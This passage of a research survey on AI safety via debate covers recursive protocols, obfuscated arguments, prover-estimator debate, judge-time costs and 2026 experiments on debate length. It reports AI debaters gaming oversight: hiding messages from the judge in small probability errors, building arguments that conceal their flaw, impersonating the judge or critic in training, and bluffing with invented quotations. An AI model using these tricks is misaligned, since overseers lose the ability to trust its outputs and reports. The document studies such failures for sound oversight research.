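The same method can shorten the judge's work at the end of a long debate. Alice writes out the calculation that determines who won, and Bob disputes one step, so the judge doesn't have to go through the whole transcript. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that for any question in PSPACE, the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. But the debaters still have to hold the long debate first. The argument about 100-digit primes takes 333 levels, so a format with a lower depth limit can't use this method to settle it.

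The proofs also assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the results hold without that assumption, and whether debates between language models need as little reading as the theory predicts.

### Challenging one step of a written argument

An earlier paper, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), used a single challenge for work that involves human judgement. Its example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The review must exclude any study with a clear methodological flaw. Deciding whether a flaw is clear takes judgement, and having people check every such decision would cost too much.

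The first debater therefore carries out the whole review in writing, predicting what a person would say wherever the instructions call for judgement. The second debater can point to one step, and a person checks only that step. The second debater wins if that step is wrong, and the first wins if it is right.

The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the judge and the honest debater. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the review. An honest second debater can find a mistake by repeating the review and comparing the results, which takes little more computation than the review itself. This works even if the opponent has unlimited computing power.

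A fixed number of human judgements can still be large. When people might disagree about a step, the first debater states a probability, such as a 75% chance that a person would see a clear flaw. If the second debater disputes it, the judge asks many people and compares their answers with the stated probability. The number of people needed depends on how much small errors in these probabilities can change the final answer. Even if an error of one percentage point in the probabilities can change the final probability by at most one point, the paper's formula requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. Constants in such proofs are often much larger than a practical version would need, but a single challenge could still need many ratings.

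If nobody objects, the first debater's final answer becomes the verdict. This default is safer than letting a claim stand because the debate ran out of levels, since one objection is always enough to expose a mistake and the second debater had the chance to object. After training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would trust the first debater's answer without any human check unless the second objected.

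The default is safe only if the second debater has a reason to object. Lechner and colleagues give a small example in which it fails. The debaters face the same question in every round, and the first debater can use a strong argument or a weak one without knowing which is which. The judge always gives the correct answer after the strong argument, but sides with the second debater after the weak one. A quarter of the time, the first debater starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If the second debater agrees, the wrong answer wins and the first debater never learns to change it, so on average at least a quarter of all answers are wrong.

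Agreeing counts as optimal in this example because the second debater aims to minimise losses in the worst case. In the worst case, the first debater always has the right answer and the strong argument, so every strategy loses every round. If the score leaves out rounds the second debater could not have won, always objecting becomes the best strategy. The expected number of wrong answers then falls to at most 1.5, however many rounds there are. A debater who earns a reward for each win would probably learn to object anyway, so the example mostly shows that the choice of goal matters.

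Long transcripts can also let a debater pass the judge a hidden message. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* considers a first debater who slightly misstates probabilities to hint at something the judge was not asked about. In a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, the hint might be that neglected maintenance caused the damage. Each error is too small to lose the debate, but the hints add up. With errors of 0.04 percentage points, revealing most of the message takes on the order of six million steps. The paper mentions limiting the length of the interaction as one possible remedy, but a format that trades depth for length needs long transcripts.

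### When the argument is too long to write

A single challenge works only if the first debater can write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this can be impossible even when the AI system's own reasoning is short. The human version of an argument should be only polynomially longer than the AI system's version, since human judgement is presumably a kind of computation, but a polynomial increase can still make it too long to write out. If the length is squared, for example, a million steps become a trillion.

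Recursion lets the first debater defend a trillion-step argument by writing out only two million steps. The debater lists the million steps that the AI system used, then expands only the disputed one into a million steps that people can check. The lowest depth limit that allows this is two.

The less the debaters can write at each level, the more levels they need. For an argument of a trillion steps that divides evenly:

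| Steps written at each level | Levels needed | Steps written in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 2,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 4,000 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 |
| 2 | 40 | 80 |

In every row, it takes about 40 bits to record which steps the second debater disputed. A computer program acting as judge could therefore find the final step equally easily in all four debates, but a person would probably also need to read some of the surrounding steps to understand it. Under the 2019 OpenAI rules, which allow up to four claims per argument, the debate would need 20 levels and so 21 rounds. Reading those rounds would take about 16 minutes, more than the ten minutes the team wanted to allow for the whole debate.

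Recursion also loses part of the 2023 protocol's guarantee. When the whole argument is written out, an honest second debater can redo the work and find any mistake. In the recursive version, nobody has worked through the trillion steps, so an obfuscated argument can hide a mistake. Debaters with unlimited computing power would not have this problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether a protocol could handle arguments too long to write down while keeping the honest debater's work manageable. The 2025 prover-estimator protocol does this for some arguments, but it needs an extra assumption about how stable the argument is.

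## How do depth and branching trade judge time against the chance of catching an error?

A recursive debate saves the judge time by following a single path down the decomposition tree, so it catches an error only if that path leads to it. Suppose a false claim rests on one false subclaim, which rests on another, and so on down to a false leaf. If the critic picks the false subclaim with probability *p* at each level, a debate of *d* levels reaches the error with probability *p*<sup>*d*</sup>. A critic who chooses correctly 90% of the time reaches it in 59% of five-level debates and 35% of ten-level debates. The critic can lose the debate after one wrong choice, because everything below a true subclaim may be true too.

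To catch 90% of false claims, in line with the OpenAI team's target, the critic has to choose correctly about 98% of the time at each of five levels, or 99% at each of ten.

### How often does a critic find the faulty step?

Mathematical proofs give a rough idea of *p*, because experts can say exactly where a proof first goes wrong. In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 look for the first error in written proofs. The model named the right step, or correctly said there was no error, in 72% of 350 olympiad-style problems and 75% of 200 university-level problems. A second method split the steps into smaller inferences and checked some of them in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It scored 81% on the olympiad-style problems and 84.5% on the university-level ones.

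If a critic chose subclaims as accurately as the olympiad scores suggest, a five-level debate would reach the error about a fifth of the time with the first method and just over a third with the second. The comparison is loose because the scores also include recognising correct proofs, and because the model had to search a whole proof at once, while a critic in a debate may have only a few subclaims to choose from. Newer models probably also do better.

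Critics can also notice an error in the wrong place. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes how a checker going through an argument step by step may accept the original mistake and reject a later step, where its consequences become visible. The effect on a debate depends on what the critic disputes. If the critic says the later claim is false, the debate can still move down to the mistake it rests on, but if the critic says the claim doesn't follow from the earlier steps, the other side can show that it does and win.

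If the critic's mistakes are independent, repeating a ten-level debate seven times would catch 95% of false claims, although each debate catches only 35%. But a critic who misreads a step once will probably misread it again.

### Arguments built to hide the error

A dishonest debater can use an obfuscated argument, in which neither debater can find the faulty step, to keep the critic from doing better than chance.

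Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number that is easy to prove composite but hard to factor. The dishonest debater claims it has no prime factors, because there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater can prove that factors exist, so one of the two subclaims must be false, but can't say which without finding where a factor lies. The dishonest debater can then split each range again. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain to the judge that finding factors is much harder than proving they exist, so failing to find one is little evidence that none exist.

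Their second construction works for any false claim F. The dishonest debater picks another claim A that is about 50% likely to be true, and argues that A is true and that A implies F. The implication is false if A is true and true if A is false, so exactly one of the two subclaims is false, and nobody who is unsure about A can tell which. The debater can defend each subclaim in the same way, which gives four subclaims with one error among them, then eight, and so on. After ten levels, one of the 1,024 leaves is false, and a critic who guesses at every level reaches it about 0.1% of the time.

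An informal version starts with a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. After enough repetitions, the dishonest debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this worked for every physics question they were studying.

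The judge can't reject every argument in which the critic suspects an error but can't locate it, because a dishonest critic can say the same about an honest argument. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in the dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a debate can support a conclusion only if critics could find a flaw by choosing steps at random. The argument must therefore be small, or robust enough that the conclusion holds unless many steps are wrong.

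### How blind choices thin out the errors

A counting problem that Barnes and colleagues described in 2019 shows why the number of errors matters. The debaters can count exactly in small ranges but only estimate in larger ones, except for one large range whose total they know. The dishonest debater claims a total for that range that is too high by *k*. That debater then estimates the count in each half, compares the sum with the false total, and adds half the difference to each estimate. Each half is now too high by about *k*/2. If the honest debater picks a half blindly at each level and the dishonest one repeats the trick, about *k*/2<sup>*d*</sup> errors remain after *d* levels.

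For example, there are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the dishonest debater claims 79,498. Suppose the estimates for the two halves are 41,500 and 37,000. These add up to 998 less than the false total, so the dishonest debater adds 499 to each and claims 41,999 and 37,499. The true counts are 41,538 and 36,960, so both claims are false and the honest debater can attack either. After ten such halvings, the debate is about a range of roughly 1,000 numbers, and the claimed count is too high by about one. If the debaters can count that range exactly, they will usually find the error. If they have to keep guessing for ten more levels, the chance that any error is left falls to about one in a thousand.

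If the original total is too high by only one, the error has about a one in a thousand chance of surviving the first ten levels. Barnes and colleagues put the limit at about log<sub>2</sub>(*k*) blind levels. With many more, the honest debater will probably find no error.

Wider branching doesn't help here. Blindly picking one quarter of a range leaves a quarter of the errors on average, the same as blindly picking half twice. The honest debater's chances improve only if the false conclusion needs more errors or the debaters can check larger ranges.

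### A critic who doesn't need to know where the error is

Li and colleagues designed a protocol in which the critic, Bob, has a known chance of catching a false claim even if he can't tell which subclaims are wrong. Alice first answers the main question. Each level then has three steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into *q* subclaims and says which are true. She loses at once if her answers, combined by the agreed rule, don't support the claim.
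2. Bob calculates how easily errors in her answers could overturn the claim. Alice loses at once if this sensitivity is above a limit, ρ.
3. Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. It becomes the claim for the next level.

At the bottom, the judge answers the question at one leaf. Alice wins if she gave the same answer, and otherwise Bob wins.

The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity. Suppose a drug counts as safe if its dose was recorded correctly and at least two of three trials found no harm. Alice says that the dose record is correct and that all three trials found no harm. Bob gives each of these four subclaims a weight, so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. A wrong dose record would overturn the conclusion by itself, so the record gets a weight of 1. Errors about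 any two trials would also overturn it, so each trial gets ½. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that meets the condition, which here is 2.5.

Bob then picks one subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, so he picks the dose record 40% of the time and each trial 20%. He has the same 40% chance of picking a wrong subclaim whether the dose record is wrong or two trials are. If he chose among the four subclaims with equal probability, he would catch a wrong dose record only 25% of the time.

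The same reasoning proves the general result. If Alice's claim is false but follows from her answers, correcting all her wrong answers would overturn it, so the wrong answers have a total weight of at least 1. All the weights sum to at most ρ, so Bob picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. The next level then starts from a false claim, and the same argument applies. After *d* levels, the probability that the debate has reached a false leaf or Alice has already lost is at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>.

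An honest Alice always wins if she can answer every subclaim she offers and can find a tree in which every step stays within the limit. Bob only needs to understand how the subclaims fit together.

### Robust and fragile arguments

In Li and colleagues' example of the published papers, suppose the conclusion holds if a majority of the papers support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If the conclusion is false, at least a sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of those she counted as supporting it, do not support it. If Bob picks at random from the papers she counted, he finds a wrongly counted paper at least a quarter of the time, so ρ is 4.

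More generally, if Alice says that a share *s* of the papers support the conclusion, ρ is about *s*/(*s* − ½). This is 2 if all of them do and 6 if 60% do. If she counts 50 supporting papers out of 99, a single mistake overturns the majority and ρ is 50. A single error also defeats an argument that needs all of its *q* subclaims, and ρ is then *q*.

The sensitivity also depends on which answer Alice defends. To show that a program has at least one security flaw, she only needs to name one, so Bob knows where to look and ρ is 1. To show that the program has no flaws, she has to defend every part of it, so ρ is the number of parts.

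The table shows how many debates it takes to catch a false claim with 95% probability, if all three levels of the tree have the same structure and the errors are as well hidden as possible.

| Alice's argument at each level | ρ | Debates needed at three levels |
|---|---|---|
| At least one subclaim is true, and Alice names it | 1 | 1 |
| A majority is enough, and all are true | 2 | 23 |
| A majority is enough, and two-thirds are true | 4 | 191 |
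| A majority is enough, and 60% are true | 6 | 646 |
| All ten subclaims must be true | 10 | 2,995 |

### What this costs in judge time

Each debate ends with one question to the judge. Assuming the judge takes ten minutes to answer it, a three-level debate with a ρ of 4 takes about 32 hours of judging per top-level question. The last column gives the number of questions the judge would face without debate if each claim had 99 subclaims.

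| Levels | Debates for a 95% chance of catching a false claim (ρ = 4) | Judge time at 10 minutes per leaf | Leaves in the whole tree (*q* = 99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 1.8 hours | 99 |
| 2 | 47 | 7.8 hours | 9,801 |
| 3 | 191 | 32 hours | 970,299 |
| 4 | 766 | 128 hours | about 96 million |

The saving disappears for arguments that need every subclaim. With four subclaims per claim, such an argument also has a ρ of 4 and takes 191 random debates at three levels. But its whole tree has only 64 leaves, so the judge could check all of them in about 11 hours and be certain of the answer.

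For robust arguments, depth takes far more of the judge's time than branching. Suppose Alice can present a hundred papers either in one list or in ten groups of ten, requiring a two-thirds majority at every step. The single list takes 11 debates and the groups take about 47. For an argument that needs every paper, the arrangement makes no difference, because a blind critic has a one in a hundred chance of catching the error either way.

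These numbers are for settling one question with 95% confidence. Training can instead judge one debate on each of many questions. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, a debater who always lied would lose at least one debate in 64 on average, while an honest one would lose none. That difference is enough to favour honesty in principle, but the signal is weak and gets four times weaker with each added level.

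The calculations also assume the judge never errs at a leaf. If the judge gets one leaf in 50 wrong, an honest Alice would lose about four of 191 debates, so a rule that rejects her after a single loss would reject 98% of true claims. The judge could compare loss rates instead, but an honest Alice would lose 2% of debates and a well-hidden liar only about 3.5%. Telling these apart with 95% reliability takes more than a thousand debates, or over 200 hours at ten minutes each.

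### Why a better protocol can't avoid this cost

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of questions to the human judge, which matches their protocol up to a constant factor. The bound holds even for a checker who sees the whole tree, has an honest Bob to help, and can choose each question after hearing the earlier answers. If every step in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker who is wrong with probability at most ε needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ<sup>*d*</sup> questions. For a ρ of 4, three levels and 95% accuracy, the bound is 58 questions, compared with 191 in their protocol.

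The proof shows that however the checker spreads *m* questions over the leaves, there is some set of leaves where changing the answers would overturn the conclusion, and the checker questions any leaf in that set with probability at most *m*/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>. If only those answers were different, the checker would usually miss the change.

This limit assumes that every leaf contains a different question, since a tree whose leaves all repeated one question would need only one answer. It also assumes that the only way to learn how a person would judge something is to ask them. Some results in complexity theory get around such limits by using the internal workings of the judge's program, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do this with human judgement. Alice may be able to reduce the judge's time by finding a different tree for the same claim, with fewer levels or a lower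 ρ.

The problem remains even without a second debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study a single AI system that has to convince a checker. They cite a proof that if the result depends on every one of many human answers, the checker has to verify them all. Their own methods for human judgement work only if the result stays the same when a small fraction of the answers change. In the version that needs the fewest checks, the number of human answers to check is roughly one divided by that fraction.

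This also explains why depth makes errors so much harder to catch in the majority example. A quarter of the top-level supporting papers must be bad, but each of those needs only a quarter of its own support to be bad, and so on. After three levels, errors in one in 64 of the relevant leaves can be enough to make the top-level conclusion wrong.

Chen and colleagues suggest making results more robust by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. That protects against one person's slip, but not against a mistake most people would make.

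### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with obfuscated arguments by letting Bob be uncertain. In their prover-estimator debate, Bob estimates probabilities for Alice's subclaims. Alice then chooses one subclaim for the next level and says whether his probability for it is too high or too low. Bob's estimates for the subclaims below it imply a new probability for it. Alice gains the difference if the probability has moved in the direction she predicted, and loses it if not. At the last level, the judge's answer replaces the new probability.

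Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. If Bob treats each subclaim as equally likely to be the false one, he can consistently say the claim is certainly false and give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If the next level goes straight to the judge, Alice can pick a subclaim and say 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 the nine times in ten that the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 the one time it is false, so her average gain is zero. Saying 90% is too high also gains her nothing on average.

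Now suppose that the claim and all ten subclaims are true, but a dishonest Bob gives the same estimates. Alice knows they are too low. Bob is completely wrong about the claim, but his estimate for each subclaim is off by only 10 percentage points. If the subclaims break down in the same way, Bob can be off by one point at the next level and a tenth of a point at the one after. By the time the judge rules, the error is so small that Alice can win almost nothing.

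Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need the honest argument to be stable, meaning that if Bob's probability for each subclaim is off by at most ε, the resulting probability for the claim is off by at most ρε. In the ten-part argument, errors of 0.1 are enough to make a true claim look false, so ρ is 10. With a two-thirds majority, Bob would have to be off by at least 0.25 on some subclaim, so ρ is 4. The paper shows that ρ equals fractional block sensitivity. An earlier version defined stability with conditional probabilities, which caused a mistake in its main theorem, and the July 2026 version corrects this.

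The rewards grow by a factor of ρ at each level, so that an honest Alice who catches Bob recovers her earlier losses. If she can earn at most 1 at the last level, she is guaranteed at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> overall. At three levels, that is 1/256 for a ρ of 4 and 1/10,000 for a ρ of 10. A dishonest Alice may also offer unstable arguments, but the theorem still limits her average reward.

Bob also needs more computation as depth increases, because he has to keep Alice's undeserved gains smaller than the reward for honesty, which shrinks with every level. Each extra level multiplies the bound on his computation by at least ρ<sup>2</sup>, or 16 when ρ is 4. In the newer protocol by Li and colleagues, Bob only has to find the weights at each level and pick a subclaim.

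Prover-estimator debate rewards honesty on average over many questions, whereas in the protocol by Li and colleagues, honest play is the best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy may also depend on how Alice plays, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times in training for every update to Alice. They prove that a suitable Bob exists, but their procedure for constructing him requires the correct answers, so real training would have to find him some other way.

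Prover-estimator debate also needs the debaters to be about equally capable. In the comments on the summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving, a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the two should be the same model or similar ones, and that a much stronger Alice could make arguments Bob has no defence against.

### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes praised the technical work in the same comments, but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The stability condition rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. A judge could always have avoided obfuscated arguments by rejecting everything that might be one, but Barnes thought the difficulty was always doing so without also rejecting honest arguments that look the same. The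 new protocol is sound, but it is complete only for stable arguments.

Brown-Cohen and Irving accept that their work doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments. They prove that a stable argument exists whenever the truth has enough independent evidence behind it. But the judge needs some reason to believe the evidence is independent, because three studies that rely on the same faulty dataset are no better than one.

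Some true claims may have no independent evidence. In the same discussion, Jacob Pfau gave the example of a debate about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, in which the judge can't see the proof. A debater could argue that the theorem makes for a natural proof, but it is unclear what a second, independent line of evidence would be.

Barnes saw two ways in which debate could still work. First, obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, or honest debaters might usually find a compact and stable argument. She thought the honest side in her own physics debates could plausibly have done better by using more independent lines of evidence. Second, a protocol might detect when the debaters would know which branch contains a flaw. Debaters who understand a primality test can quickly tell whether a step in its proof is right, but they can't tell which range of numbers contains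 a factor. A protocol that could detect this difference could accept the primality proof, even though it is fragile.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and debate only the less precise ones. This would remove one large class of fragile arguments. It would help less with a claim such as "this contract contains no harmful clause", which is true only if every clause is harmless, because people must judge whether each clause is harmful.

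### A toy model of the best depth

More depth leaves the judge with an easier question but gives the critic more chances to go wrong. A toy model with invented numbers shows how the two effects combine. In the model, the judge wrongly accepts a false claim 40% of the time without debate, and each level of depth halves that error rate. The critic chooses correctly with probability *p* at each level, and a false claim wins if the critic ever chooses wrongly. The table shows how often the judge rejects a false claim.

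| Levels | Judge's error rate | *p* = 0.75 | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 72% | 78% |
| 2 | 10% | 51% | 73% | 86% |
| 3 | 5% | 40% | 69% | 89% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 31% | 64% | 90% |
| 5 | 1.25% | 23% | 58% | 89% |

The first level of recursion is worth having only if *p* is above 0.75, the second only if it is above 0.89, and the third only if it is above 0.95, because each halving of the judge's error rate removes less error than the one before. When *p* is 0.9, two levels are best, but the second adds only one percentage point and, under the 2019 OpenAI rules, requires the judge to read about 1,000 more characters. When *p* is 0.98, four levels are best.

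More depth helps true claims in this model. The honest side only has to defend a true subclaim at every level, so if the judge is equally likely to err against true claims, a true claim's chance of winning rises from 60% with no levels to 90% with two and 95% with three. If half of all claims are true and *p* is 0.9, overall accuracy peaks at 82% with three levels. A designer who mainly wants to reject false claims should therefore stop earlier than one who also wants to accept as many true claims as possible.

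The best depth also depends on how far the judge's error rate falls as questions get smaller. If it stops falling at 10%, perhaps because small claims are hard to understand out of context, every level after the second makes the judge less likely to reject a false claim and no more likely to accept a true one.

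## Do more rounds make debates more accurate in experiments?

Several experiments from 2026 vary the number of turns in a debate, but not the depth of recursion. Few other experiments, if any, seem to have compared different depth limits. The distinction is easy to miss because some researchers call a debate with more turns "deeper".

The results still matter for recursive debates, which also have many turns. In most of these experiments, the first critique helped the judge, at least when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers. Later turns helped with some judges and tasks, made no difference with others, and occasionally made the judge less accurate.

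### Choosing the best of many answers

Arcadia Alignment imitated debate training by sampling many versions of each turn and favouring those that did best with the judge. The debater was usually Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the judge was a weaker model, usually Qwen3.6-35B. Keeping the best of 20 answers selects more strongly for whatever does well with the judge than keeping the best of five, so it imitates a longer training run. The main measure was how often the chosen answer was correct.

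The 28 questions in the study were programming problems from LiveCodeBench, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems from miniF2F to prove in Lean. The researchers picked questions that Sonnet answered correctly in 5% to 60% of attempts, to leave room for improvement.

With no critic, choosing answers by the judge's score can lower accuracy. Suppose one answer in ten contains a mistake that makes the judge score it above any correct answer. The highest-scoring of ten answers is then wrong at least 65% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 20 at least 88%. This kind of over-fitting happened on LiveCodeBench, where the judge's scores rose while accuracy fell. On the ARC puzzles, by contrast, choosing by the judge's score raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

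Adding a critique reduced the over-fitting on LiveCodeBench and Lean. The judge accepted fewer answers, and the chosen answer was correct more often. A rebuttal from the first debater raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC but lowered it on Lean. The judge's approval also rose more on Lean than on the other tasks, so the debater had apparently persuaded it to accept faulty proofs.

Longer debates also contain more text, which might have explained the gains. To test this, the researchers let Sonnet think for longer before answering, with a budget as large as the longest critique and rebuttal combined. Debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC, but the extra thinking helped more on Lean.

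These patterns broadly held with other debaters and judges, and on 30 questions the researchers picked at random from those Sonnet sometimes got right. But with so few questions, small differences could easily be due to chance. Sonnet also debated with its reasoning turned off, so critics often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before reaching a real one, which made the judge suspicious.

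The cost, already about $500 per question, grows exponentially with the number of turns, so this method can't test much longer debates.

The method would also take human judges far too long. The judge scored every combination of answer, critique and rebuttal, or 50,000 transcripts per question. A person who spent one minute on each transcript would need more than 800 hours per question.

Some of the benefit probably came from that reading. In a follow-up comment on the study, one of the researchers separated the effect of averaging the judge's scores over many critiques from the effect of keeping only the most damaging critique. Averaging helped a lot, while keeping the most damaging critique made little difference except on LiveCodeBench with a rebuttal. A judge who reads one critique per answer might therefore gain less than these results suggest.

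### A counterexample that was also wrong

One of the study's transcripts shows what a further turn might have to address. The problem is to find the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The proposed formula fits the example in the problem but is wrong in general. Two critiques test it on a star with two arms of length one, where it gives 6.

The first critique also gets 6, and the judge still gives the formula a 59% chance of being right. After the second critique gets 4 and says the formula is wrong, the judge's estimate drops to zero. Arcadia Alignment presents the second critique as a success.

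The correct value is 5. The first step always reaches the end of one arm, and getting from there to the end of the other takes four more steps on average. Both the formula and the critic's counterexample are wrong.

The judge reached the right verdict here for a partly wrong reason. If the next round of a recursive debate had been about the 4, the proposer could have shown that the 4 was false. Under a rule that lets the last round decide the whole debate, the wrong formula would then have won. An experiment that stops after one critique can't detect this problem.

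### Google DeepMind's training runs

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained the debaters instead of choosing among their answers. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both debaters, Alice and Bob, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite acted as judge. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for secondary-school students. The experiment used three formats: Alice's solution alone, her solution with Bob's critique, and her solution with Bob's critique and her rebuttal.

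With no critic, Alice soon learned to fool the judge, for example by writing comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all of her solutions did this. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%.

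In preliminary runs with the same judge, adding a rebuttal did not help further. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. With this weaker judge, each turn helped. Debates with a critique and a rebuttal kept the judge's verdicts accurate for longest and produced the most accurate solutions from Alice. The weakened judge with a rebuttal led to almost the same accuracy as the normal judge with only a critique.

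Judging by the transcripts, this may be because Bob often bluffed when Alice could not reply, inventing quotations or falsely claiming that she had misread the problem, and the weakened judge was easily swayed. The judge paid more attention to the mathematics when Alice could reply, even though her replies were not especially good arguments and included bold type, capital letters and accusations against Bob.

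In another training study, described earlier, extra turns had the opposite effect: the critic learned to save its attack for the last turn. The critic spoke last in that study's longer format, whereas the proposer spoke last in DeepMind's. The studies differ in many other ways, so the order of speakers may not explain the different results, but an experiment on the number of turns should at least keep the same side speaking last.

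Two of DeepMind's side experiments are closer to recursive debate. In the first, which had no critic, Alice had to write each solution as short numbered steps so that the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than without this rule and then fell quickly, perhaps because the formatting distracted Alice from the problem. Small steps alone therefore didn't protect the judge, but in a recursive debate an opponent would also point the judge to the step most likely to be wrong.

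Preliminary debates that allowed draws as verdicts did no better than training without a critic, and sometimes did worse. These draws did not come from debates running out of levels, so they provide little evidence about truncation.

DeepMind's judge also had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct, not whether a particular step was. A solution with a flawed step can still end in the right answer, so even after Bob finds a flaw, the judge may have to solve the whole problem, which recursive debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

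### Rebuttals when the critic may agree

The clearest null result on rebuttals comes from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* and a shorter online post by the same researchers, *When does debate help a weak judge?* The paper uses programming and logic problems, and the post adds mathematics. In these debates, which were run without training any of the models, the critic chooses whether to agree with the proposed answer. The judge then sees the answer alone, the answer with the critic's opening response, or a full debate with further speeches from both sides.

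The table shows the judge's score, from 0 to 1. The score gives equal weight to verdicts on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't do well by accepting every answer.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Answer alone | With critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
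| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

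The critic's opening raised the score by 0.14 or more in three of the eight rows. The later speeches raised it slightly in four rows and lowered it in the other four. Their largest effect was a drop of 0.05 for the weakest pair of models on mathematics. On programming and logic, in the three pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases.

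When the proposer kept defending the answer without a critic, mathematics scores were 0.07 to 0.11 lower than when judges saw the answer alone, because the judges accepted more wrong answers.

Debate helped most when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them. On programming problems, the gpt-oss judge often failed to check these claims. A review of its correct verdicts found that it had checked the answer itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of cases with one. That would be a serious problem in a recursive debate, where the outcome depends on the judge checking the last claim.

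### Why the studies disagree about rebuttals

| Experiment | What the critic does | Effect of the first critique | Effect of later turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcadia Alignment, LiveCodeBench | Always attacks | Reduces over-fitting | Helps |
| Arcadia Alignment, ARC-AGI-1 | Always attacks | No over-fitting to correct | Helps |
| Arcadia Alignment, Lean | Always attacks | Reduces over-fitting | Harms |
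| Kenton and colleagues, normal judge | Learns to attack | Helps | No benefit in preliminary runs |
| Kenton and colleagues, weakened judge | Learns to attack | Helps | Helps |
| *When does debate help a weak judge?* | Agrees or disagrees | Helps with abler pairs | Little or no effect |

One likely reason is whether the critic is allowed to agree with the answer. A critic that can choose a side reveals its opinion in the first response. In the pairings where debate helped on programming and logic, the judge's score ended up within three percentage points of the critic's, so the judge had little more to gain from hearing the critic argue. If the critic attacks every answer, the judge learns very little from the attack alone and more from seeing whether it holds up against a reply. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and it doesn't account for the harm on Lean.

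The benefit of extra rounds also depends on the judge's ability. A rebuttal helped DeepMind's weakened judge but not its normal judge, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems without help. If this holds for recursion too, extra levels should help most on questions the judge can't answer alone.

The experiments also measured different things. Arcadia Alignment and DeepMind measured whether answers became more accurate, while the study in which the critic could agree measured the judge's verdicts. Later speeches that leave verdicts unchanged might still help in training, for example by giving the debaters more varied arguments to learn from.

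### What the earlier experiments found

Parrish and others ran the first human experiments in 2022, testing debates of one and two turns about long reading passages from the QuALITY dataset. Neither version significantly improved the judges' accuracy, according to Kenton and colleagues. In 2023, Michael and others found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled humans, but not when they were copies of GPT-4.

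In 2024, Khan and others reported gains with language-model debaters when the judge could not see the passage. The same year, a team led by Kenton found smaller and less consistent benefits on tasks where the judge could see everything.

Letting the judge ask questions between rounds doesn't seem to have helped much either. It had no significant effect on accuracy in preliminary tests for *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, in line with what Khan and others had found.

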